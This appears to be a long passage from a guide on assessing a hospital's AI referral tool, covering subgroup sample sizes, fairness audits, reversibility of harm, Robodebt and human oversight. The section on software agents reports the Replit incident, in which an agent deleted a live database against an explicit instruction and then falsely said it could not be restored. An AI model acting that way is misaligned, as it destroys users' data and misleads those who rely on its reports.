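### Fixing a margin and sizing the sample

A large test of the whole population can reveal almost nothing about a small group. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) describes a system that fails 2% of the time for most people but 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of the population. If the limit is a 5% failure rate, an audit of 400 cases drawn from everyone would have about an 85% chance of certifying the system. An audit of 1,600 would be almost certain to certify it, because a larger sample only gives a more precise measure of the average, which is below the limit. The auditor would need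 31,200 cases to check the small group with the same sampling method.

The number that matters for sensitivity is smaller still, because only people who have the disease count. Suppose the test of the referral tool includes 100 urgent cases from group B, and the tool detects 80. The Wilson score interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a percentage, is:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

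Here p is the observed sensitivity, 0.80, n is the number of diseased cases, 100, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 71% to 87%. The method also works for small samples with extreme results. If a tool detects 20 cases out of 20, the usual textbook formula gives an interval of zero width at 100%, while Wilson's gives about 84% to 100%.

For group B, the interval includes very different levels of future performance. The table shows how the interval narrows as the test gets larger, if the tool keeps detecting 80% of cases.

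| Urgent group B cases in the test | 95% interval for sensitivity | Misses a year in group B (80 today) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 53 to 116 |
| 400 | 76% to 84% | 65 to 97 |
| 1,600 | 78% to 82% | 72 to 88 |

With 100 cases, the tool might spare 27 patients in group B each year or fail 36 more. This result is unclear under the hospital's rule, so the tool does not pass for now.

Because the rule requires a result no worse than present practice, the hospital also has to set a margin for group B. With a margin of five percentage points, it would accept the risk of up to 20 more misses a year in that group. A tool exactly as sensitive as the staff would need to be tested on about 500 urgent group B cases to have an 80% chance of passing, even if the hospital knew the staff's sensitivity exactly. A margin of two points would limit the extra misses to eight a year but require about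 3,100 cases. The hospital sees 400 such cases a year, so it would have to wait nearly eight years or pool its data with other hospitals.

The manufacturer can save time by collecting past letters about patients who later turned out to have urgent disease, instead of waiting for new ones. These letters can be used to measure sensitivity but not predictive value, because the proportion of sick patients would be far higher in the test than in the clinic.

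Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues (2024), in *Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images*, based the size of the London eye-screening test on its smallest main ethnic group, Black patients, and its rarest serious outcome, the growth of abnormal new vessels in the eye. They calculated that 100,000 screening visits would yield only 100 to 150 such cases among Black patients. The lower end of the confidence interval could then differ by up to five percentage points between ethnic groups purely because of their sizes. With 200,000 visits, they expected about 300 cases among Black patients and 600 in each of the other two groups, which would cut the difference to about one point, the limit they had agreed on beforehand. This made the results about equally precise for each group, whether or not the systems were equally accurate.

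Some groups will stay too small to test reliably, whatever the hospital does. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that a group of only a few people may give no conclusive evidence of bias, however large the gap looks. Reporting "no significant difference" for such a group misleads readers, because the result depends as much on the number of people tested as on how the tool behaves. The hospital should record the result as unknown.

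The burden of proof affects how many people a manufacturer has an incentive to test. If a tool passes unless someone demonstrates a significant gap between groups, the manufacturer benefits from testing few people in a group, because a small sample makes a gap harder to demonstrate. Requiring the manufacturer to demonstrate adequate performance for each group gives it a reason to test more. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues for this second kind of measure because it encourages developers to gather data on small groups.

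A pass-or-fail verdict can easily change when its uncertainty interval includes the limit. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran fairness audits of the same models while changing how the computer did the arithmetic. Six of the 17 verdicts whose interval included the limit changed, compared with none of the other 43. The comparison was made after the fact and most of the contrast came from one set of models, but it gives another reason not to treat a narrow pass on a small group as settled.

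### What tests of medical AI have found

Rudnicka and colleagues ran eight commercial systems on the 202,886 screening visits in north-east London and compared the results with the final human grade. The systems' sensitivity for disease that needed referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. For the more severe grades, each system's sensitivity usually varied by less than two percentage points between groups of patients. The researchers concluded that the systems performed equitably.

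The less severe cases complicate that conclusion. The English screening programme requires human graders to detect more than 85% of patients who need referral. One system, Artelus's DRISTi 2.0, would meet this standard, with 87.2% detected overall on gradable photographs. But it detected 91.0% of cases among White patients and 83.9% among Black patients, and the whole 95% interval for Black patients (82.8% to 84.9%) was below the standard. A buyer who looked only at the overall figure would miss this. Rudnicka and colleagues traced most of the variation between groups to mild retinopathy with damage near the centre of the retina, where a late referral may do less harm than it would for severe disease. The buyer should decide before the test which grade of disease the standard applies to.

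False alarms varied more. Among patients with no visible disease, the gap in false alarm rates between groups ranged from 0.5 to 44 percentage points within a single vendor's system. In this programme a false alarm sends the photographs to a human grader, so it mostly takes up staff time. The same gap would be much more serious if a positive result led directly to treatment.

Human graders' accuracy also varied by age group. Over eight years at two London centres, the first person to grade the photographs correctly referred 99.4% of the youngest patients with active severe disease but 91.7% of those aged 75 or over. A system that does worse for older patients might still be no worse for them than present practice, so the hospital needs figures by group for both.

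The same gap in error rates can have different causes. Most models give each patient a score and flag everyone above a threshold. The scores may separate sick from healthy people less well in one group, which calls for a better model. Or they may separate them equally well but run higher in one group, so the same threshold flags more healthy people in that group and misses more sick people in the others.

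In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models for both faults, using data from two hospitals that record race. Within each hospital, they found no significant difference between race groups in how well any model ranked sick patients above healthy ones. But false-alarm rates differed significantly between groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. At the first hospital, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates in the median model was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the second, it was six. Groups with the fewest false alarms tended to have the most missed cases, as one would expect if the threshold were at fault.

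The ranking result is weaker than it sounds, because the typical test at the first hospital could not reliably detect a gap in ranking quality smaller than about 0.08, on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Lotfinia and colleagues warn that a non-significant difference is not evidence of equal performance.

Their results also show why groups should be compared within a hospital. When they pooled patients from all the hospitals, significant ranking differences between race groups appeared in 40 of the 117 models, partly because the groups came from the hospitals in different proportions. They also resampled patients rather than images, since several X-rays of one person are not independent evidence. Counting each image separately made the false-alarm gap expected by chance look less than half its actual size.

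### A gap can reopen at another hospital

A manufacturer's results for different groups may not hold where the buyer works. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on data from a Boston hospital and measured how often each missed disease in different groups. Several training methods narrowed the gaps between groups on the Boston data without much loss of accuracy. But in five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic they examined, models with smaller gaps on the Boston data tended to have larger gaps on X-rays from elsewhere.

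One of their examples moved a model the other way, from Stanford to Boston. At Stanford, the rates at which the model wrongly cleared sick women and sick men differed by 0.1 percentage points. In Boston they differed by 3.2 points, to the disadvantage of women, because the error rate had risen by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. Choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original site was also a poor way to find one that would be fair elsewhere. Choosing models whose internal data revealed less about patients' demographic characteristics worked better on average.

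Later work gives weaker support for the same conclusion. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) compared two versions of a method for protecting groups that the data do not label. The simpler version was slightly better on eye photographs like those used in training, including for the worst-served group. The fuller version had higher accuracy, averaged over the classes, on photographs from handheld cameras (69.1% against 66.8%), but that difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Overall performance can also fall. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy people they correctly clear) at outside sites, and it recommends local testing before clinical use.

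The hospital should therefore repeat the group test on its own letters. It can run the tool alongside staff for some months, without letting the output affect patients' care, and check the results against later diagnoses. A manufacturer's results from elsewhere help the hospital decide whether this trial is worth running but cannot replace it.

### Responding to a gap

If the tool serves group B less well, the manufacturer can first look for more data from that group. New letters help most when the model was trained on too few like them. Where real examples are scarce, some developers generate artificial ones. *FairGen* (2026) reports a chest X-ray model that ranked female patients more accurately than male ones, scoring 0.76 against 0.71. After training with synthetic images, the score for men rose to 0.74, which accounted for most of the narrowing in the gap. Synthetic letters would need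 more caution, because a generator trained on few letters from group B may reproduce the developers' idea of how those patients' doctors write.

Setting separate thresholds is quicker. The manufacturer could lower the score at which a group B letter counts as urgent, so that the tool catches more cases in that group but also raises more false alarms. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model, although they did not test any correction themselves. The hospital would have to know each patient's group and use it in the decision. Where the groups are defined by race, this conflicts with a wider change in medicine. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions moving away from race-based tools. Setting thresholds by scanner or letter template raises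 fewer objections and may address the cause more directly.

Another option is to narrow the tool's intended use to group A. If staff kept sorting group B's letters by hand, they would miss 80 urgent cases a year in that group, the same number the tool is estimated to miss. The hospital would keep the whole improvement in group A, and group B would not be exposed to the risk that the test's estimate is wrong. However, the hospital would have to keep paying those staff and reliably identify group B's letters. Patients in group B might also reasonably ask why the new service excludes them, and the manufacturer would have less reason to improve the tool for them.

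The hospital could instead add a check, such as a nurse who reads every group B letter that the tool marks as routine. How much this helps depends on the errors the nurse catches, which may also differ between groups. If no remedy brings the tool's performance for group B up to the standard, the hospital should refuse the tool.

Each of these responses aims to help group B or at least protect it, but a demand for equality alone would also allow the manufacturer to close the gap immediately by making the tool worse for group A. At 80% sensitivity in both groups, the tool would miss 320 urgent cases in group A and 80 in group B, just as staff do today. It would be perfectly consistent, but 200 more patients in group A would wait in the wrong queue than with the original tool, and nobody in group B would be better off. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. The problem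 is also practical, since Yang and colleagues warn that forcing error rates to match often lowers overall performance.

The hospital can avoid this by setting a minimum that the tool must reach in every group, without penalising it for exceeding that minimum in some. The manufacturer would then gain nothing by worsening the results in group A. The hospital's own rule works this way, with present practice as the minimum.

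The gap between the groups can still widen under this floor. The floor also carries over any neglect in present practice, so the hospital can raise it for a group it has served badly. Even a group that meets its floor may include patients whom the tool serves badly. *DuetMoE* (2026) points out that similar group averages in medical imaging can hide large differences between individuals. The hospital should read each missed letter as well as count them, because a pattern among them may reveal a group that nobody thought to test.

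## Rate how far errors can be undone

To apply its acceptance rule, the hospital needs to know how many patients with missed referrals still reach a specialist in time for full treatment. Two tools that miss the same number of referrals can cause very different amounts of permanent harm.

### Undoing a decision and undoing its harm

A clerk can change a referral from "routine" to "urgent" in seconds, but if the patient has already spent eight weeks in the wrong queue, a tumour may have spread. A supplier who calls an output reversible because staff can change it hasn't shown that the harm it causes can be undone.

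| Question | Answer for a referral wrongly marked "routine" |
|---|---|
| Will anyone notice the error? | Often only if the patient gets worse |
| Who will notice? | Usually the patient or the family doctor |
| How soon? | After days or months, depending on the disease |
| Can the hospital withdraw the decision? | Yes, by moving the patient to the urgent queue |
| Can treatment restore the patient's earlier chances? | Yes for some diseases, but only for a limited time |
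| What does the correction cost? | An urgent appointment, and sometimes harsher treatment |
| Who pays? | The hospital pays for the care; the patient bears the pain, worry and lost earnings |

The answers depend on each other. A right to a second opinion doesn't help a patient who doesn't know about the error, and a correction that works early may be useless later. The analyst should therefore estimate the last moment at which a correction still works and compare it with the time that errors take to surface. Suppose a cancer stays curable for ten weeks. If patients with missed referrals usually come back after six weeks, most of them recover, but if the "routine" label reassures their doctors and they come back after twelve, the same error does permanent harm.

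Who pays to correct an error also affects whether anyone corrects it. If patients have to take time off work and argue with a receptionist, those who can't will suffer permanent harm more often. A hospital that bears none of the cost has little reason to look for errors itself.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments. It used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months with no income, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight that year. Officials then treated the benefits as overpaid unless the person could prove otherwise, sometimes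 with payslips from more than five years earlier.

In principle, these errors were easy to reverse. People could ask for a review or appeal to a tribunal, and the government could cancel a debt and refund the money. From 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge those rulings in court but kept using the method against other people.

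In 2021, the Federal Court of Australia approved a class action settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* and said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. Large-scale refunds began only in 2020, so someone who paid in 2016 could have waited about four years for a refund.

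The refunds could not undo the harm people suffered before they were repaid. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving demands for repayment. In its 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government paid A$112 million in the first settlement and agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million. Together these come to more than three-quarters of the sum the government had collected, though settlements reflect legal risk as well as harm.

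An official could have correctly rated a single debt as reversible, but that rating would not have accounted for how few people could tell that the calculation was wrong, or how many needed a correction at once. A review office that handled 1,000 cases a week would take more than eight years to get through 433,000.

### What the official scales measure

The United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) judge the severity of a harm by its scale, its scope and its "irremediable character". The UN human rights office's 2012 guide to the principles explains the third term as any limit on the ability to restore people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before the harm. Under this test, cancelling a debt is not enough if the person has meanwhile lost a home. The principles also tell companies to deal first with the most severe harms and with those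 that delay would make irremediable. For the hospital, that would mean looking for missed cancers before missed hernias.

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a non-binding method for assessing how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, builds on the same test. It divides severity into scale, scope and reversibility, and treats probability separately. Rating reversibility separately from seriousness helps because a serious harm may be easy to repair while a minor one may be permanent. Scope includes the time frame of a harm and the number and vulnerability of the people affected. An assessor who also marks a harm as less reversible because it lasts a long time would therefore count its duration twice.

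Canada combines these qualities in a single scale. Federal departments that automate decisions about the public must complete a questionnaire, which assigns the system to one of four impact levels. Before an amendment in June 2025, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* described the usual effects of Level I decisions as "reversible and brief" and those of Level II as "likely reversible and short-term". Level III effects could be difficult to reverse and ongoing, and Level IV effects were "irreversible and perpetual". The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive*, a November 2024 draft of the amendment, kept this order but changed the first level to "easily reversible". It also proposed that departments make appeals timely, effective and easy to access.

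The amendment came with an updated questionnaire with more detailed questions about impacts, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The current guidance, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026), defines the levels by the size of the impact, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". The levels also vary with duration and reversibility, the context in which the system operates and the risk attached to its data. An earlier version distinguished the levels by reversibility and duration alone, although the questionnaire already scored other factors.

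Before the amendment, the directive allowed departments to fully automate decisions at Levels I and II but required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

The scoring can hide an irreversible harm. The current questionnaire allows up to 169 points for risk, at most 52 of them from questions about impact. A system with the worst possible impact score and no other points would reach 31% of the maximum, which puts it at Level II, "moderate impact", even before any credit for mitigations. Few real systems would score zero on everything else, but low scores in other areas can still offset permanent harm. Under the guidance, departments also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a department that has never checked whether it can repair its errors gets the same score as one that has shown it can. The hospital's rule instead counts an unclear result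 as a failure.

An assessor can easily rate the decision instead of the harm, as one completed form shows. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that sorted a backlog of old unemployment insurance claims awaiting recalculation. The model predicted whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that officials could close the claims with no expected change. The department rated the effects as reversible and brief, partly because each claim involved "a one-time single decision". But a claimant whose file was wrongly closed would remain underpaid until someone reopened it.

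The form lists a median loss of C$300 and an average loss of C$900 in such cases, so most losses would be small but some much larger. It records that claimants can challenge a decision and that staff can override the model, which supports the rating. But it also records that the system cannot produce reasons for its decisions, and a claimant who does not know that a recalculation would have raised their benefit has little reason to challenge the decision. The department could have tested its rating by recalculating a random sample of the closed claims and counting the people it had underpaid.

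Article 7 of the EU AI Act lists what the European Commission must consider before it adds a use of AI to the Act's list of high-risk systems. One criterion is how far an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available. An outcome that has an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible, even if an official can cancel the decision that caused it.

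That exclusion is too blunt to serve as a scale, because it would class both an extra week of pain and a death from untreated cancer as "not easily reversible". The criterion also guides the Commission's choice of which uses to regulate, rather than a hospital's decision about whether to accept a particular tool. A hospital can still adopt the presumption by treating every harm to health as permanent until it has evidence that patients recover. It can then use the UN test to judge whether they have recovered fully.

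### Why irreversibility counts beyond expected harm

Reversibility also matters when deciding whether to use the system at all. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when its value might become clearer later. They showed that losing future choices counts against any irreversible step, even for someone who cares only about the average result. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of being able to change course when new information arrives.

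Suppose a deployment gains 12 units of benefit in each of two periods. There is also a one-half chance that it causes 30 units of harm in each period, and the hospital learns whether it does so at the end of the first. The expected result for the first period is:

12 − (½ × 30) = −3

If the hospital can withdraw the system, it will do so when the system proves harmful and keep it otherwise. The result in the second period is then either 0 or 12, for an average of 6. If the hospital can't withdraw it, the second period has the same expected result as the first.

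| | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital can withdraw the system | −3 | +6 | +3 |
| The hospital cannot withdraw the system | −3 | −3 | −6 |

The system and its chance of causing harm are the same in both rows, but it is worth deploying only in the first, where it can be withdrawn. The ability to withdraw is worth 9 units. An analyst who looked only at the expected result for the first period would miss that value and reject the system in both cases.

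The ability to withdraw the system helps only if the hospital measures harm and acts on it. Otherwise a harmful system keeps running and the expected total stays at −6, even if the contract allows withdrawal. Withdrawal also brings losses, such as a cancellation fee, the cost of rehiring staff or the time they need to recover lost skills. The hospital has a one-half chance of bearing these losses, so the expected total is 3 minus half of them. Deployment stops being worthwhile once they exceed 6 units. If withdrawal would lose 10 units, the hospital should still withdraw a harmful system, because keeping it would lose 18, but it should not have deployed the system in the first place. Restoring an earlier version of the model may lose less than removing the whole system.

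The hospital may do better still by first trialling the tool alongside staff, without letting it affect care. If the trial could reveal the problem during the first period, the hospital would gain nothing in that period but could expect to gain 6 in the second, twice as much as from immediate deployment. However, such a trial will miss some harms, including those that arise because staff come to rely on the tool.

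Waiting can also do irreversible harm, because patients whom a good tool would have saved may die while the hospital collects more evidence. In the example, waiting is better because the first period has a negative expected result. If the chance of harm were one in four instead of one in two, the first period would bring an expected gain of 4.5 units, and waiting would lose that gain. The argument from option value therefore supports caution only when the hospital counts permanent harm under present practice as well as under the new system.

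### Software agents

A software agent uses an AI model to take actions in other software, such as editing files, booking appointments or paying invoices. It may act faster than anyone can check, so its safety depends heavily on whether people can undo its actions. Edits are often easy to undo, but deletions, payments and messages need more care. Deleted data can be recovered only if a copy survives. A bank may recall a transfer, but the recipient may already have spent the money. Someone who receives a patient's diagnosis by mistake can read and forward it within seconds, after which the disclosure can't be undone.

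In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, publicly documented such a failure while building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

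The deletion was reversed only because a copy existed and Lemkin ignored the agent's claim that it could not be undone. A user who believed the agent might have abandoned the data or built a new database over the old one. An agent's output is poor evidence of whether its own error can be undone. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was separating the databases that agents use for development from those that serve customers. He also pointed to the company's backups, which let a user restore a whole project.

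A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state that lets people return to the moment before an action. A backup is a separate copy, usually made on a schedule, that survives damage to the original. How much either can undo depends on details that an assessor can check. If backups run every midnight, restoring one after an error at 5 p.m. can lose 17 hours of work. If the company keeps backups for 30 days and nobody notices the error for 45, every remaining copy contains it. An agent with permission to delete both the data and the backups can leave nothing to restore. The company should also practise restoring the data, because an untested backup may not work.

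Engineers can make other actions reversible by delaying their final effect. An email program can hold messages for ten minutes, a payment system can hold large transfers until the next day, and a deleted file can stay in a recovery folder for a month. Such delays are a problem for urgent messages and for data that should be erased promptly for privacy. They help only if someone checks for errors before the delay ends.

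Restoring software to an earlier state may not undo an error's effects outside the computer. Suppose an agent cancels 200 hospital appointments by mistake and the booking system offers the slots to other patients. A checkpoint can restore the old calendar, but by then two people may expect to see the same doctor at the same time. The hospital should therefore rate how far each type of action can be undone, including its outside effects. An average across all actions would hide a rare but serious error, such as one confidential letter sent to the wrong person among 10,000 harmless edits.

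### The permanent share for the referral tool

In the running example, 60% of the patients whom staff wrongly put in the routine queue return in time for full treatment. The permanent share, meaning the share of uncorrected errors whose harm cannot be undone, is therefore 40%. Staff miss 400 urgent referrals a year, so present practice causes:

400 × 0.40 = 160 permanent harms a year

If the share is the same in both groups, 128 of these patients are in group A and 32 in group B. The other 240 patients may still have spent weeks in pain, which the hospital tracks separately as temporary harm.

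To measure the share, the hospital can trace patients who turned out to have urgent disease after waiting in the routine queue. Specialists then judge from each record whether full treatment was still possible when the patient returned. They should not know whether staff or the tool chose the queue, because this could influence borderline judgements. For a year's 400 missed patients, a share of 40% has a 95% interval of about 35% to 45%, or 141 to 180 permanent harms. For the 80 missed patients in group B, the interval is about 30% to 51%. The hospital could narrow both intervals by using several years of records.

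Some patients will have moved away or died elsewhere, and the hospital must decide how to count them. Assuming that they all suffered permanent harm would make present practice look worse and the tool easier to accept, so it isn't a cautious assumption here. The hospital should calculate the result both with and without it and see whether its decision changes.

The tool may also have a different permanent share from the staff, even if it misses fewer patients. Staff might mostly miss slow diseases with vague symptoms, while the tool misses fast-growing cancers described in unusual words. A trial alongside staff cannot measure the tool's share directly, because the staff's labels still decide how soon each patient gets care. But the hospital can compare the diseases in the two sets of missed referrals. If the tool's set contains more diseases that quickly become untreatable, the hospital should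 raise the 40% figure before applying it to the tool.

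## Measure whether human control works

The permanent share applies to errors that get past the staff, so the hospital also has to measure how many of the tool's errors the staff stop. A nurse reads every letter that the tool marks as routine and can move the patient to the urgent queue before the label takes effect. The nurse's catch rate is the share of the tool's errors that the nurse corrects.

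### Three forms of control

People can control an AI system by approving each output, by supervising it and intervening when something looks wrong, or by stopping it.

The nurse's check is a form of approval, applied to individual labels. It can catch a single misread letter, but it depends on the nurse paying attention to thousands of labels that are nearly all correct. A manager who watches the weekly number of urgent labels, and investigates if it drops, is supervising the tool. Supervision can reveal a fault that affects hundreds of letters, but not a mistake in one. Stopping the tool limits how long a fault lasts, but doesn't help patients who are already in the wrong queue.

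Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers all three forms for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must understand what it can and cannot do, and be able to monitor it for unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The provider either builds these measures into the system or specifies them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to put in place.

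The article does not generally require a person to approve every output, but it makes an exception for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control or asylum. Article 26 requires deployers to choose people with competence, training and authority to oversee any high-risk system.

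Neither article sets a minimum catch rate. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence of that. But it requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A nurse can be aware of this tendency and still accept a wrong label at the end of a long shift. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers argued that the law should go further. In their earlier experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

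Oversight of the most advanced general-purpose models is also getting harder (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for the UK AI Security Institute, December 2026).

### Why a reviewer may miss an error

Psychologists studied automation bias in cockpits and control rooms long before hospitals had AI. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide limited attention. For example, a nurse who has just read 400 correct labels will usually be right to concentrate on something else.

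Time pressure makes this worse. The tool marks up to 98,200 letters a year as routine, and 200 of those labels, about one in 490, are wrong. One nurse checking all of them over 250 working days would read about 390 letters a day, with little more than a minute for each in a seven-hour shift. About four letters a week would be mislabelled. The hospital could employ more nurses, but the tool would save no staff time if checking a letter took as long as sorting it, so managers have a reason to keep the check short.

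Reviewers may also lack information. If a family doctor's letter omits a patient's weight loss, a nurse who sees only the letter cannot know about it either. The problem is worse if the screen shows a summary written by the tool, because it may leave out the same detail the tool overlooked. A nurse who can open the patient's record or phone the practice has a better chance of finding the error.

Finally, a reviewer may notice an error but have no authority to correct it. A nurse may need a consultant's signature to change a label, or a manager may complain about every extra urgent appointment. In either case, the nurse may never record their doubts in the patient's file.

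### The chance that an error takes effect

The correct formula for the chance that an error gets through is:

P(error takes effect) = P(system is wrong) × P(reviewer accepts the output, given that it is wrong)

The last term equals one minus the catch rate. The reviewer's own error rate, which the hospital may already have measured, can replace it only if the reviewer's errors are independent of the tool's. The tool misses 10% of urgent referrals, and a nurse sorting letters without it misses 20%. If their errors were independent, both would miss 10% × 20% = 2%, or 40 of the 2,000 urgent patients.

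In the example, the hospital mixes letters that the tool has wrongly marked as routine into the nurses' normal work and finds that the nurses catch 20% of them. At that rate, they catch 40 of the tool's 200 errors a year and miss 160, four times as many as the calculation based on independence predicted.

| | Missed today | Tool would miss | Nurse catches | Missed after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
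| Group A | 320 | 120 | 24 | 96 |
| Group B | 80 | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| Both | 400 | 200 | 40 | 160 |

All of the improvement for group B depends on the nurse, because the tool alone would miss as many urgent patients in that group as staff do now. In group A, the tool accounts for 200 of the 224 patients whom the new process would spare.

The nurses' errors are not independent of the tool's, partly because letters that are hard for the tool are often hard for people too, and partly because the tool's label influences the nurse who reads it. The hospital can separate these causes by having other nurses read the same letters without the label. Suppose they recognise 100 of the 200 as urgent. They normally recognise 80% of urgent letters, so a rate of 50% shows that the letters the tool missed are harder than average. Nurses who see the label catch only 40, which suggests that the label leads them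 to miss another 60. More training in reading difficult letters might help with the first problem, and hiding the label until the nurse has made a judgement might help with the second.

The formula needs another term if the reviewer can also reject correct outputs. Let m be the share of urgent referrals that the tool misses, c the catch rate, and w the share of correct "urgent" labels that the reviewer wrongly changes to "routine". The share of urgent patients who end up in the wrong queue is then:

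m(1 − c) + (1 − m)w

If w were only 2%, nurses would wrongly downgrade 36 of the 1,800 patients whom the tool had correctly marked as urgent, which would cancel nearly all of the 40 catches. The hospital in the example avoids this by letting nurses upgrade letters but not downgrade them. It still has to count unnecessary upgrades as false alarms.

### What reviewers do when the advice is wrong

A catch rate of 20% is similar to what researchers have measured among trained staff. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers caught the AI's error in 30% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and followed the AI in the rest. Their overall performance still improved substantially with the AI. A hospital could therefore see better average results and wrongly conclude that its staff were catching the AI's errors.

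An older experiment showed that wrong suggestions can mislead even experienced specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

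These figures do not apply directly to a clinic. The AI was simulated, and nearly a third of its later suggestions were wrong, far more than most hospitals would tolerate. Radiologists might be more careful with real patients, but they would also have less reason to expect an error, because errors would be rarer.

Experiments outside medicine also gave little reason to assume that adding a person improves the result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. This is a demanding comparison, because a team can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than a person without AI. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, before today's models. Still, the analysis found that combinations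 were most promising on tasks where people outperformed the AI, as MIT Sloan reported. This matters for the referral tool, which is better than the staff at finding urgent cases.

Newer trials have found that combining doctors with AI has benefits, but does not necessarily do better than AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed cases better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. Doctors using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

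The most useful trials for the hospital deliberately give doctors wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

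Doctors who received only correct recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received incorrect ones in three cases, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the loss on them was about twice as large. Using the AI was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group used it. The course may have made the doctors more careful, which the trial could not test without an untrained group, but it did not make them reliable reviewers.

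Less experienced staff may be more easily misled by incorrect AI feedback. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a radiography experiment in which incorrect feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall but by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points. A hospital that assigns its most junior staff to check the AI's output could therefore lose much of the protection it expects.

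A hospital may not be able to count on its nurses to check a poor AI tool much more closely than a good one. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* used results from three randomised experiments with 3,502 participants to build a simulation. It estimated that people's reliance on AI rises only modestly as the AI becomes more accurate. The simulation left out time pressure, which could change the result in a busy clinic.

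### Explanations, sources and warnings

Showing a reviewer why the system reached its answer does not reliably help. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Sources can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers with citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

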